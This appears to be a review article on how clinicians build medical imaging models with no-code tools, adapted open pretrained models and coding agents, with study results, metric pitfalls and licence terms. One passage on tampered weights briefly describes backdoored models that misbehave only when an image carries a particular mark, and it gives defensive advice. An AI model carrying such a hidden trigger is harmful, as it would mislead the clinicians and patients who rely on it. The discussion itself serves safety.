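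In the polyp study, a no-code tool called Neuro-T was more accurate than a model that Gong and colleagues had previously coded. The coded model sorted polyps and tumours into four categories, from harmless to advanced cancer, with 67.3% accuracy. Neuro-T reached 75.3% with the same images after almost 27 hours of training. On new images from four hospitals, one of which had also supplied training images, its accuracy was between 73% and 80%. The Create ML model, which took three minutes to train, was about 73% accurate. The coded model was older, so a new one coded by an expert might have done as well as Neuro-T or better.

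The choice of tool can matter as much as the choice between a tool and an expert. *Code-free deep learning for multi-modality medical image classification* (2021) compared six platforms by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. Amazon's platform averaged 93.9, Google's 92.0, and Apple's 72.0. These tools have changed since then, so the ranking may have too.

These studies show that a clinician with a good no-code tool can get about the same accuracy as an expert on clean, labelled images. This isn't very surprising, because their models often start from similar pretrained networks and learn from the same images. The comparison also begins after much of the difficult work is done. The Touma study compared only how well two people could train a model. An experienced retinal surgeon had already labelled every scan, and the team had fixed the test set in advance,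 so the resident had little opportunity to make data mistakes that an expert might have caught.

The studies provide much less evidence about how the models would perform in care. Curators had removed images with noise or poor contrast from the dataset used in the glaucoma comparison, but a clinic can't exclude patients whose images are poor. Gobira and colleagues describe an earlier Create ML model that judged whether photographs of premature babies' eyes were clear enough to use. Its sensitivity was 100% on a small validation set but 86% on a set closer to real practice.

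The review by Wong and colleagues gives similar examples. A no-code model that recognised the stages of cataract surgery had a precision of 81% on its own data but 54.2% on outside videos. Its accuracy fell only from 96% to 93% because most stages are absent at any given moment, and accuracy also counts the stages a model correctly leaves out. Another model, for diabetic eye disease, did not decline and kept an accuracy of 97% on outside images. None of these figures measures whether a model changed a treatment decision or helped a patient.

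### An average precision of 0.987 and a quarter of fractures missed

Bachir and colleagues trained their fracture model on a public set of 420 X-rays, 130 of which showed a fracture. On the 42 test images, Vertex AI reported that the model had an average precision of 0.987 and classified 23% of the fractured images as normal. Both figures can be correct, because average precision measures how well the model ranks images, while the number of missed fractures depends on the classification threshold.

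To calculate average precision for fractures, the software sorts the X-rays from the highest predicted probability of fracture to the lowest. At each fractured X-ray in the list, it calculates what share of the X-rays up to and including that one are fractured. Average precision is essentially the average of those shares. Suppose that four of ten X-rays show fractures, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40, and that the six normal ones are all below 0.30. Every fracture ranks above every normal X-ray, so the average precision is a perfect 1. But at a threshold of 0.5, the model misses one of the four fractures, the one it scored at 0.40. A threshold of 0.35 would catch all four without a false alarm.

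Vertex AI gave an overall precision and an overall recall of 90.5% each, and these figures are also easy to misread. When a model must put every image into one of two groups, each mistake counts as a false alarm for one group and a missed case for the other, so overall precision and recall both equal the accuracy. A clinician who mistook the 90.5% recall for the sensitivity would think the model missed about one fracture in ten.

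The tool's saved output contained percentages but no counts. The percentages are consistent with the model finding 10 of 13 fractures in the test set and correctly classifying 28 of 29 normal images. With only 13 fractures, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 50% to 92%. The team also couldn't tell whether some patients had X-rays in both the training and test sets, because the dataset didn't identify patients.

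A threshold of 0.5 allows at most one false alarm for each fracture found, which may be too strict for a tool meant to keep doctors from missing fractures. A lower threshold would probably have caught more. The clinician should choose the threshold on the validation images, because choosing it on the test images would inflate the final score.

Members of the same team then tried Vertex AI on a much larger dataset. In *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs*, Bachir, Bachir and colleagues (2026) used 9,540 images, half of them with signs of glaucoma that called for a referral. The model's average precision was 0.974, slightly lower than the fracture model's, but it missed a much smaller share of cases. It found 91% of the diseased images and correctly classified 94% of the others. In a screening programme where 2% of people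 needed a referral, however, about three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms.

The glaucoma team also split the data by image rather than by patient. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, an October 2026 study of rare brain diseases, has the same weakness and recommends that future studies split by patient.

A report can also contain conflicting figures. In *Deploy your own machine learning model with no coding expertise*, Singh and Agrawal (2025) describe training a polyp detector on Vertex AI as medical residents. They report an average precision of 100% on ten test images, but a recall of only 54.5% and a precision of 64.5%. These three figures can't all come from the same calculation, because an average precision of 100% means that every threshold gives perfect precision or perfect recall. Small datasets are a particular risk with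 these tools. For example, in *Code-free machine learning for classification of central nervous system histopathology images*, two platforms reported about 80% accuracy on meaningless labels.

### Tools that run inside a hospital

Most commercial tools require a clinician to copy images out of the hospital's archive, convert them from DICOM (the standard format for medical images), and upload them to a company's servers. Each copy increases the risk that patient data will leak, and the hospital or the dataset's owner may forbid the upload. Create ML avoids the upload by training on the user's Mac, and Gong's team ran all three of its tools on its own computers.

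Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Boston, built its own platform. *No-code machine learning in radiology*, by Elton, Dasegowda and colleagues, describes how it runs behind the hospital's firewall and fetches images straight from the archives during training, without saving them to disk. By default it splits images by patient, which avoids the leakage described above. It can also split them by hospital, so that the test patients come from hospitals whose images were not used in training.

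The team tested the platform on broken collarbones, using 4,135 X-rays from 2,039 patients. The final test used 1,666 X-rays from two sites whose images were not used in training. The model had a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 87% and an AUROC of 0.95. This is stronger evidence than a test on a random split of the data would give. However, both sites belong to the same hospital network, and the team had excluded X-rays with metal artefacts or an incomplete view of the bone.

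A programme manager who couldn't code then used the platform to train a model to find ultrasound images with patients' personal details on them. The model was right on 99.9% of nearly 13,000 test items, and the team used it to help remove such images from a research dataset. But such images are rare, so a model could miss many of them and still be highly accurate overall.

The platform sets the threshold where sensitivity plus specificity is highest, which is the automatic method that Van Calster and colleagues advise against. Someone still has to write a script to connect a model to newly taken scans, and any clinical use needs approval from the hospital's AI governance board and a long trial on live data.

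i2b2 is free software that many academic hospitals use to find groups of patients, such as everyone with diabetes and a certain blood test result. *i2b2-ML* (Klann, Mendis and colleagues, 2026) describes an added module that trains a model inside i2b2, so researchers don't need to export patient records. The user defines one group with a condition and one without it, and the module learns to tell them apart using logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors such as age and blood glucose and converts the total into a probability.

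The module can also ignore data from a set period before the diagnosis, which helps keep out giveaways such as early treatment for the disease. In a test on 100,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, training took 76 minutes. Klann and colleagues don't report how accurate the model was. The module isn't yet fully no-code, because users still have to type some commands in a structured text format.

### Have coding agents overtaken these tools?

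Google shut down AutoML for text in June 2025 and AutoML for video in July 2025, according to Google Cloud, and now directs those users to adapt its Gemini models instead. A resident could no longer repeat the video half of the Touma study with Google's AutoML. Training on still images remains available and is listed in Google Cloud's *Tutorials overview*, but the platform, Vertex AI, is now called the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026).

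In March 2027, Google will also close the Vertex AI feature that helps explain a model's predictions. It suggests replacing the feature with free software libraries, which require code. A coding agent can write that code. It can also split images by patient, save the raw counts and record every setting, all of which would have helped the teams behind the 2026 studies. But no published study seems to compare an agent with a no-code tool on the same medical images, so it isn't clear that agents produce more accurate models. For a clinician with a few hundred labelled images and a Mac, Create ML may still be the quicker way to find out whether an idea is worth pursuing.

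## Adapting open pretrained models

Most no-code tools start from a pretrained network that the vendor picked. A clinician who instead downloads a pretrained model and adapts it directly can choose one already trained on medical images. Developers call a model open when they have published its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They may still keep the training data secret or restrict how people use the model.

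As with the no-code tools, a pretrained network needs fewer labelled cases because it already recognises basic visual features, which it can learn without labels. RETFound, a model for retinal images, learned from about 1.6 million unlabelled images by reconstructing hidden parts of them. To fill in a missing stretch of blood vessel, a network has to learn what retinal vessels look like. The clinician's labelled cases then only have to teach it which patterns indicate a disease. The developer has also done most of the computing, so adapting the network may take minutes on a laptop or a few hours on one graphics card.

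### Three ways to adapt a model

The easiest way is to use the model as it is, which can work well if it was trained for exactly the task in question. In *A Few Cases Are All You Need* (Nagaraju, Abrahamsen and colleagues, 2026), TotalSegmentator, a free program that outlines organs on scans, scored a Dice of 0.951 for livers on CT. MedSAM3, a general model that outlines whatever structure the user names, scored 0.545 for livers and 0.044 for gallbladders without adaptation.

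General medical models can also miss obvious disease. InfoQ (2025) describes a tester who gave the first version of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, a chest X-ray with clear signs of tuberculosis, which the model reported as normal. One case can't show how often this happens, but Google warns in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) that the model is not meant for deployment without clinical fine-tuning.

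A second way is to use the pretrained model only to describe each case. The network turns an image into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, called an embedding. Similar images get similar embeddings. The clinician saves the embedding of every labelled case and fits a simple classifier to them, usually logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in the embedding, and p is the probability of disease. Fitting the classifier means finding the constant b and the weights w₁ to wₙ that make p match the labels most closely, without changing the pretrained model.

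For an embedding of only two numbers, the values might be b = −2, w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = −0.5. For an X-ray with the embedding (2, 1), the sum is −2 + 3 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 62%. For an X-ray with the embedding (0.4, 1.2), the sum is −2 and the probability is 12%.

Suppose a radiologist has 300 labelled chest X-rays, one per patient, and 120 of them show a pneumothorax. An image encoder such as MedSigLIP, which Google describes in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), converts each X-ray into a row of numbers. The radiologist fits a classifier on 200 rows, which takes seconds, and tests it on the other 100, of which 40 have a pneumothorax. Because the classifier has more weights than there are training patients, it could match every training label by memorising quirks of those X-rays. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights, and to choose the strength of the penalty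 by checking performance on training rows held back from fitting.

If the classifier finds 34 of the 40 cases, its sensitivity is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 93%. Starting from a pretrained model reduces the number of cases needed for training, but a precise test still requires just as many.

Real datasets are often about this size. *Do Existing Preconditioners Improve Biomedical Tabular Foundation Learning?* (2026) includes one with 314 breast samples and 768 numbers for each. The model in *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) reached an AUROC above 0.90 with even fewer cases, training on eight scans with bleeding into the brain's fluid-filled spaces and eight without. Detecting this bleeding was one of the tasks the model did well on, so other findings may need more scans.

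The third way is fine-tuning, which continues the training on the clinician's own cases and changes the pretrained model's weights. Changing all of them takes the most computing, and with few cases the model may lose some of what it had learned. A common compromise is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. If W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns, the adapted grid is

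W′ = W + BA

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and r is a small number such as 4. A grid of 384 by 384 has 147,456 weights, but with r = 4, B and A together have only 3,072.

Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared several amounts of fine-tuning on DINOv2, a general image model trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures. The smallest version of LoRA trained 74,113 of 22.1 million parameters. For bowel polyps and breast ultrasound, adjusting 0.24% of the model gave most of the available benefit. Fine-tuning can also greatly improve medical models. According to The Decoder, it raised MedGemma's score from 59.7 to 71.5 for detecting pneumothorax and from 32.8 to 94.5 for classifying tissue samples.

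### The main open tools

nnU-Net is the standard alternative to a pretrained model. It trains a segmentation model, which outlines organs or lesions, from scratch. It first measures properties of the dataset and then uses rules to set the network's structure, the size of the image pieces it processes and the training schedule. A clinician supplies scans and outlines and makes few technical decisions, although running it takes some typed commands. The researchers behind *Spatial Normalization for Cross-Domain Retinal Layer Segmentation in Optical Coherence Tomography* (2026) used its scripts unchanged, as a black box. Researchers also use it as a yardstick for coding agents. nnU-Net's developers recommend it for most 3D segmentation, but accept that a fine-tuned pretrained model does better on ordinary colour photographs.

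MONAI is a software library for medical imaging, maintained by NVIDIA, King's College London and other institutions. It offers separate tools for labelling images, training models and connecting them to clinical systems, and more than 40 ready-made models. Each model is packaged with its weights, settings and code, so another hospital can run it in the same way.

TotalSegmentator and MedSAM are ready-made models for outlining structures in medical images. TotalSegmentator, which uses nnU-Net, was trained on 1,204 CT scans to outline 104 structures, and it runs with a single command. A log in NIH's *TotalSegmentator on Biowulf* shows version 2.18.0 in use in August 2026. MedSAM was trained on more than 1.5 million images with outlines. The user draws a box around a structure and the model traces it, so MedSAM is less automatic than TotalSegmentator but isn't limited to a fixed list of organs.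 Its successor, MedSAM3, accepts the structure's name instead of a box.

MedGemma takes medical images and text as input and produces text. Google released MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as a basis for clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes a larger version for hospital servers and a smaller one for phones and laptops.

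TabPFN is for tables, such as a spreadsheet with one row per patient and columns for age, blood tests and outcome. It processes the labelled rows and the new patients' rows together and predicts the new patients' outcomes in one pass, without adjusting its weights to the clinician's data. This is similar to how a language model picks up a pattern from examples in a prompt. Its developers trained it on artificial tables to recognise how columns can relate to an outcome (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The first version handled about 1,000 rows, and TabPFN-3 handles up to a million.

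These tools have very different licences. Helmholtz's *nnU-Net* gives that tool's licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.

| Tool | Current version | Licence | Stated limits on clinical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 2 | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |
| MONAI | 1.6.0 (June 2026) | Apache 2.0 | None; MONAI permits use in clinical pipelines |
| TotalSegmentator | 2.18.0 | Some tasks free only for non-commercial use | TotalSegmentator's developers state that it is not a medical device or intended for clinical use |
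| MedGemma | 2 | Google's own terms | Regulatory authorisation where applicable |
| TabPFN | 3.5 | Code Apache 2.0; weights non-commercial | No production use without a commercial licence |

A permissive licence doesn't mean that a regulator has approved a model built with the tool.

### How many local cases, and what happens at another hospital

Nagaraju and colleagues measured how many labelled scans it takes to adapt MedSAM3. They used LoRA to train it on five abdominal organs, with 1, 2, 5 or 10 scans per organ, and tested it on scans from a different dataset. Going from one scan to five raised the average Dice score by 10.6% on CT and 24.2% on MRI, while going from five to ten added only 4.4% and 3.5%.

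With ten CT scans, the adapted model scored 0.93 for the liver, 0.90 for the kidneys and spleen, and 0.71 for the pancreas. nnU-Net did much worse with so few scans, scoring 0.39 for the pancreas on CT and 0.11 for the spleen on MRI. Adapting MedSAM3 to one organ took three to five hours on one graphics card.

Nagaraju and colleagues conclude that ten scans are enough for "clinically useful segmentation", but they measured overlap with reference outlines and did not test whether the results helped surgeons or radiologists. The result also depends on the organ. When they adapted the model to the heart with ten MRI scans, it scored 0.64 for the right ventricle, while the best competition entry, trained on 86 cases, scored 0.91. Their most striking comparison is also doubtful. Two established programs, one of them TotalSegmentator, scored almost exactly zero for the gallbladder on both CT and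 MRI. Nagaraju and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between datasets, but the same scores could occur if the files numbered the organs differently.

Kutlusan and Li looked at how far accuracy falls on images from other institutions. They trained each model on images from one source and compared the adapted DINOv2 with networks trained from scratch. These are the Dice scores for two of their three tasks:

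| Test images | Adapted DINOv2 | Plain network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound, same source as training | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Breast ultrasound, BrEaST dataset | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Breast ultrasound, BUS-UCLM dataset | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Bowel polyps, same source (Kvasir) | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Bowel polyps, CVC-ColonDB dataset | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Bowel polyps, ETIS dataset | 0.70 | 0.63 |

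The adapted pretrained model and the plain network performed about equally well on images from the training source. Both did worse on images from elsewhere, but the pretrained model's performance fell less. A clinician who tested only on images from the training source would have missed both the drop and the advantage of pretraining. However, the pretrained model drew lesion edges less precisely and missed small lesions more often. All 380 images in CVC-ColonDB contained a polyp, but the pretrained model outlined nothing in ten of them, while the plain network outlined something in every image.

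A simple classifier on embeddings can also transfer between hospitals. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) reports that a model for classifying microscope slides of stomach tissue had an AUROC of about 0.84 at hospitals that had supplied no training slides. Setting it up at a new hospital took ten unlabelled slides, from which the software estimated the average embedding there. Using the average from the training hospitals instead lowered the AUROC by only 0.002. But the new hospital would still need labelled slides to check whether the model works there.

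### Inherited flaws

An adapted model is still shaped by the data it was first trained on, which the developer may not have fully disclosed. Google trained the first MedGemma on both public and proprietary datasets, according to InfoQ. Outsiders can't fully check where the data came from when Google hasn't released it.

The model's training data may therefore include the test cases. MIMIC-CXR was among MedGemma's public training datasets, so a clinician who adapts MedGemma and tests it on MIMIC-CXR may be measuring memorization. Splitting the clinician's own data by patient doesn't prevent this, because the leak happened before the clinician downloaded the model. Comparing files may not reveal the overlap either. Kutlusan and Li found that all 60 images in one popular polyp test set also appeared in another, although no two files were identical. The safest test images are recent, unpublished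 ones from the clinician's own hospital. TabPFN largely avoids the problem because its pretraining used no real patient data, as its maker, Prior Labs, points out.

Models built on a pretrained model can also inherit its biases. If a skin model was trained on few pictures of dark skin, its embeddings may leave out details that distinguish rashes on dark skin, and a classifier that uses those embeddings can't recover them. Developers have published more than 1,000 models derived from MedGemma, according to Faisal, so one flaw in the original could affect many of them. Measuring sensitivity separately for each patient group can reveal such a flaw if each group has enough cases.

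A pretrained model's licence terms also carry over to adapted versions. Prior Labs applies its non-commercial terms to fine-tuned versions of TabPFN and to the model's predictions. A doctor may compare TabPFN with an existing risk score for research, but routine use on a ward would normally require a commercial licence. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), which cover MedGemma, prohibit any use that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. If Google reasonably decides that this is likely, it can end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model and everything derived from it.

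Finally, someone may have tampered with the weights. Anyone can upload a model to a public repository under a name that resembles a trusted one. Some file formats can hide code that runs when the user opens the file. An attacker can also alter the weights so that the model misbehaves only when an image contains a particular mark, and an ordinary test would probably miss this. Version 1.6.0 of MONAI fixed a flaw that allowed command injection and turned off one kind of unsafe file loading by default. Clinicians can lower the risk by downloading weights from the developer's own page and choosing a format such as safetensors that stores only numbers. They can also compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer published.

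### Are open models less safe?

Open models let a hospital do things that a closed commercial service usually doesn't. Their drawbacks are that anyone can alter them and no company watches how people use them, and some people argue that this makes them less safe than commercial services.

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patient data need not leave the building. TabPFN works offline once the user has downloaded the weights, and *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a Japanese university hospital that runs language-model agents on site. A hospital can also keep using the exact version it tested, whereas the owner of an online service can change or withdraw a model, as Google did with AutoML for text and video. Because the hospital has the weights, its staff or an outside auditor can run as many tests as they like and examine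 the embeddings for signs that the model is reacting to the scanner instead of the disease.

However, a hospital that has the weights still doesn't know what data the model learned from, and someone still has to test it. If the hospital freezes the surrounding software along with the model, it also misses security fixes. For example, a hospital that stayed on an older version of MONAI would keep the security holes that version 1.6.0 closed. It can keep the weights and update the software, but should then rerun its tests. Google has published no accuracy scores for the compressed version of MedGemma 2 that runs on phones, according to Faisal, so a clinic that wants to use it offline will have to measure its accuracy itself.

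## Coding agents that build a model from a clinician's description

A no-code tool limits a clinician to the options its vendor provides, and adapting a pretrained model requires the clinician to choose the model and the method. A coding agent can make these choices from a description in ordinary words.

### From a request to a trained model

Zhao and colleagues built a system for clinicians around a coding agent, which was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of their study. The system is mostly written instructions for the agent. The researchers published them, so anyone can read what is meant to happen at each step.

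The agent first discusses the request with the clinician. It can ask which patients the model is for, how the clinician defines the outcome, where the labels came from and how staff would use the result. It can also check the dataset and point out problems, such as too few cases. This discussion may change what the clinician asks for. When one clinician wanted a model for eight kinds of skin lesion, the agent suggested a second model just to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The agent is not allowed to start building until the clinician sends one exact sentence. A paraphrase doesn't count, so an offhand remark can't start hours of training.

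The agent then turns the request into a structured specification. One request asked for help distinguishing melanoma from moles and added, "Please try your best to not miss a single case." The specification for it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task type | Classification |
| Clinical objective | Tell melanoma from a mole |
| Risk preference | Favour sensitivity |
| Input | Image |
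| Output | Probability of melanoma |
| Measures to report | AUROC, sensitivity, specificity |
| Measure that decides between versions | AUROC, higher is better |

The clinician checks the plan and approves or corrects it. The last row matters most because the agent will keep or discard every later change based only on the number in that row. It is also the row that a clinician who hasn't studied statistics is least able to judge.

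Next, the agent writes a first working program. If the dataset identifies patients, the agent must keep all of a patient's images in the same set. If there is no validation set, it makes one from 20% of the training data.

The agent then tries to improve the program in up to 30 rounds on two graphics cards. In the earlier version of the study, each round allowed 40 minutes of training. The agent tries one idea per round, such as a different network or a way of giving rare cases more weight, and keeps it only if the chosen measure rises on the validation set. It is instructed not to pause for questions during this phase. The clinician gets an email when the work is done.

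The agent does not use the test set in these rounds. At the end, it picks the version with the best validation score, which is likely to be somewhat inflated after so many attempts, and runs that version once on the test set. The agent must report even a disappointing result and may not go back to improve the model. It also writes a user guide in plain language.

These rules are sensible, but some protect the clinician only if the agent follows them correctly. The agent writes the code that calculates the scores, so a mistake in that code could distort all 30 rounds and the final test. The agent also runs the final test. A clinician can check some of this without reading code, because the system saves the model's prediction for every test image in a file that opens in a spreadsheet. The clinician can count the missed cases and false alarms in that file and use them to calculate sensitivity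 and specificity, which should match the agent's report. A more cautious clinician could keep the test images on a different computer until the model is finished.

### Twelve tasks

Zhao and colleagues tried the system on twelve tasks, including classifying skin lesions, finding wrist fractures in children, and outlining the lobes of the lungs on chest X-rays. The amount of data ranged from 105 hip X-rays for training and validation to 86,524 chest X-rays. The table compares the agent's first and final versions on the test sets for four of the tasks.

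| Task | Measure | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight kinds of skin lesion | Sensitivity for melanoma | 0.678 | 0.742 |
| | Specificity for melanoma | 0.813 | 0.910 |
| Melanoma or mole | AUROC | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| | Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 0.602 | 0.909 |
| Wrist fractures, with a box drawn around each fracture | Positive predictive value | 0.774 | 0.817 |
| Wrist fractures, with boxes on only 5% of the images | Sensitivity | 0.507 | 0.717 |
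| | Positive predictive value | 0.963 | 0.939 |

The rounds of revision clearly helped. But the table measures improvement over the agent's own first attempt, so it doesn't show whether an engineer would have built a better model from the same images.

The results also don't fully meet the clinicians' requests. The melanoma request was for a model that wouldn't miss a single case, but at 80% specificity the final model missed about one melanoma in eleven and wrongly flagged one mole in five. A model can be sure of catching every melanoma only by flagging every image, so the clinician also needed to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms.

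The last wrist task tested whether the agent could handle incomplete labels. Only 425 training images had boxes around the fractures. The other 7,637 were labeled only as having a fracture or not. The agent wasn't told this in the request but found it when inspecting the data. It trained a model on the images with boxes, used that model to draw boxes on thousands of the others, and then trained a new model on both sets of images. Sensitivity rose by 21 percentage points, with slightly more false alarms. The agent made its last successful change in round 17, and nothing it tried later improved the model.

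Zhao and colleagues present this as the agent's own idea. The agent did work out the method by itself, but their published instructions gave it a strong hint that it needed one. The instructions include a rule, marked as important, against training only on the fully labelled images when others have weaker labels.

### The chest-drain experiment

One of the twelve tasks began with the clinician's suspicion that a pneumothorax model might be reacting to chest drains, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model would work worst on the patients who need it, those whose pneumothorax has not yet been diagnosed.

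ChestX-ray14, the collection the agent used for training, doesn't record which X-rays show a drain, so the agent first built a drain detector using a smaller set of these X-rays on which people had marked the drains. On its test images, the detector found every drain and was 97.1% accurate overall. Zhao and colleagues then used it to label the rest of the X-rays.

With these labels, the agent could divide the X-rays into four groups (pneumothorax and drain, pneumothorax only, drain only, and neither) and draw equally from each during training. Half of the X-rays with a drain then showed a pneumothorax and half didn't, so the drain was no longer a useful clue. In an earlier version of the study, which used a different collection, about 60% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax showed a drain, compared with 10% of those without, and the presence of a drain alone predicted pneumothorax with an AUROC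 of 0.746.

In that earlier version, the agent also gave the network a second output for detecting drains, then trained the rest of the network to make that detection fail. This pushes the network to discard information about drains while keeping the information needed to recognise a pneumothorax.

Zhao and colleagues measured how closely the model's output followed the presence of a drain. Some correlation is legitimate, because people with a pneumothorax are more likely to have a drain. The researchers therefore used a partial correlation, which removes whatever the true diagnosis can explain and measures the link that remains. A value of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. The partial correlation was 0.53 for an ordinary model and 0.07 for the corrected one.

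The corrected model also did much better on the patients who matter most, those who haven't been treated yet and so have no drain on their X-rays. On these X-rays from Nagoya, a hospital that had supplied no training images, the AUROC rose from 0.701 with the ordinary model to 0.898 with the corrected one. A hospital that tested the ordinary model on all its X-rays together could easily have missed how weak it was on this group.

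The correction doesn't always work this well. In the earlier version of the study, the partial correlation fell only from 0.48 to 0.26. Patients with a drain made up about 10% of those without a pneumothorax, but they accounted for 60% of the ordinary model's false alarms and 31% of the corrected model's. The drain labels also came from the detector, and nobody checked them all by hand. Most importantly, a clinician had already identified the problem that the agent fixed, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would have found it by itself.

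Even after a successful correction, the agent can set the wrong threshold, as it did in the user guide discussed earlier. The default there has about 60% sensitivity and 84% specificity, which contradicts the guide's statement about which error is worse. Among 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a pneumothorax, that default would miss eight cases and raise about 157 false alarms.

Thirty rounds of improvement can't be expected to catch an unsuitable threshold. If the agent chooses between versions of the model by AUROC, as it did in the earlier version of this experiment, the threshold doesn't affect the score, so the model can keep improving while the threshold remains unsuitable. A clinician can ask the agent for a table of missed cases and false alarms at several thresholds, and use it to choose a threshold.

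Zhao and colleagues also surveyed six clinicians about the system. According to the paper's abstract, all six wanted external testing, but the results section gives the number as three. Either result suggests caution about using such models on patients. The researchers share that caution, and their instructions require every user guide to describe the model as a research product that is not meant for clinical decisions.

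### Why the scores rose so much in a year

Other researchers have tested coding agents on medical images without a clinician, and their results seem to contradict each other. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, December 2025) tested three agent systems, AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, on 20 tasks from medical imaging competitions. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and had 24 hours and a powerful graphics card for each task. Most of their entries ranked in the 0th percentile.

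In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four ordinary coding agents on 13 tasks of outlining structures in medical images. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and had no graphics card, internet access, pretrained models or human help. On the nine tasks with two-dimensional images, the best programs the agents wrote reached 99% of the average Dice score of nnU-Net, the standard self-configuring tool. On the other four tasks, which used 3D scans, they reached 85% with neural networks and 88% with older methods. A session with Claude cost about $2.70.

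Newer language models explain part of the change. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development*, repeated all 20 ReX-MLE tasks with GPT-5.5 and a new way of organising the agents' work. They beat the best earlier result on 19 tasks and tied on the other. On outlining strokes in MRI scans, for example, the Dice score went from 0.04 to 0.71. For three of the tasks, they also ran the three older systems with GPT-5.5, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the workflow. These are the best scores in each group for two of those tasks:

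| | Outlining tissue on microscope slides (Dice) | Finding diseased teeth on X-rays (average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Older systems with GPT-5 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Older systems with GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| New workflow with GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Human competitors | 0.78 | 0.40 |

The newer model produced nearly all of the improvement on the microscope slides but none on the teeth, where the improvement came entirely from the workflow. The new system first examined the data and tried several kinds of solution in parallel. For the teeth, it settled on a standard object detector combined with rules about the order in which teeth grow. The human scores allow only a rough comparison, because the competitors trained on more data and were tested on different images.

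Kenia and colleagues' results give mixed support to their conclusion that the choice of language model was secondary. On the stroke task, ML-Master scored 0.00 with GPT-5, 0.46 with Google's Gemini and 0.65 with Claude. On the teeth task, no combination of agent and language model scored above 0.20.

Many of the early failures had Dice scores close to zero, which usually means that something in the program is broken. The agents struggled with the file formats of 3D scans and with microscope slides too large to fit in memory. They often overlooked nnU-Net, used only 10 to 20% of the graphics card's memory, and ran one experiment at a time. Giving them three days instead of one helped little on most tasks. In a separate test on older competitions, the agents still fell short when the researchers gave them the winners' descriptions of their methods. They came closest to the human competitors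 when rating the quality of CT images, the only task that didn't require a separate file for each prediction.

Human supervision can make up for an older language model. In *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?*, Moris and Orlando (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4, which came out before GPT-5. They gave the agent "skills", written instructions for jobs such as reviewing the literature, preparing the data or planning the next experiment. A researcher reviewed the output of each stage and started the experiments, but never had to correct the modelling code. The resulting models came sixth of 15 in both parts of the microscope slide competition and 31st of 125 in a skin lesion competition. Each model took two to seven days.

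That is a much better result than GPT-5 achieved on the microscope slides in ReX-MLE, and it was measured on the competition's hidden test set. But a clinician may not be able to repeat it, because the researcher had to judge whether each proposed design made sense, which takes knowledge that a clinician without machine-learning training lacks. Moris and Orlando also ran each experiment only once and didn't compare their models with ones that people had built in the same amount of time.

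The ReX-MLE tasks also mostly involved 3D scans or huge microscope slides, while nine of the 13 tasks in the Cao study used ordinary two-dimensional images. The agents in the Cao study also did worse on 3D scans, perhaps partly because they had no graphics card. nnU-Net needed a median of 27 hours on a graphics card to train on each 3D task, and the agents had at most eight hours on an ordinary processor. Memorised solutions probably don't explain the agents' good results, because eight of the 13 tasks came from datasets published after their training data ended, and they did at least as well on the two-dimensional tasks among those eight as on the older ones.

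Because the studies measured success in different ways, similar results can look very different. Kenia and colleagues ranked each agent against only the ten best human entries, so an agent that finished below all ten was in the 0th percentile, even if it would have beaten many weaker teams. On one task, outlining blood vessels in the brain, R&D-Agent had a Dice score of 0.73, which was 83% of the human reference score of 0.88 but put the agent in the 3rd percentile. The 3D results in the Cao study, at 85 to 88% of nnU-Net's, might have looked just as poor in a ranking.

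A percentage of nnU-Net's score has the opposite problem, because it can make a poor result look good. The 99% compares an average Dice of 0.602 with one of 0.605, and those averages mix easy and very hard tasks:

| Task | nnU-Net | Best agent program | Agent outlines with a Dice below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart chambers on ultrasound (CAMUS) | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0% |
| Defects in caesarean scars on ultrasound | 0.740 | 0.718 | 14% |
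| Narrowed heart arteries on X-ray (ARCADE) | 0.560 | 0.576 | 28% |
| Narrowed heart arteries on X-ray (CARDIAG) | 0.090 | 0.152 | 74% |

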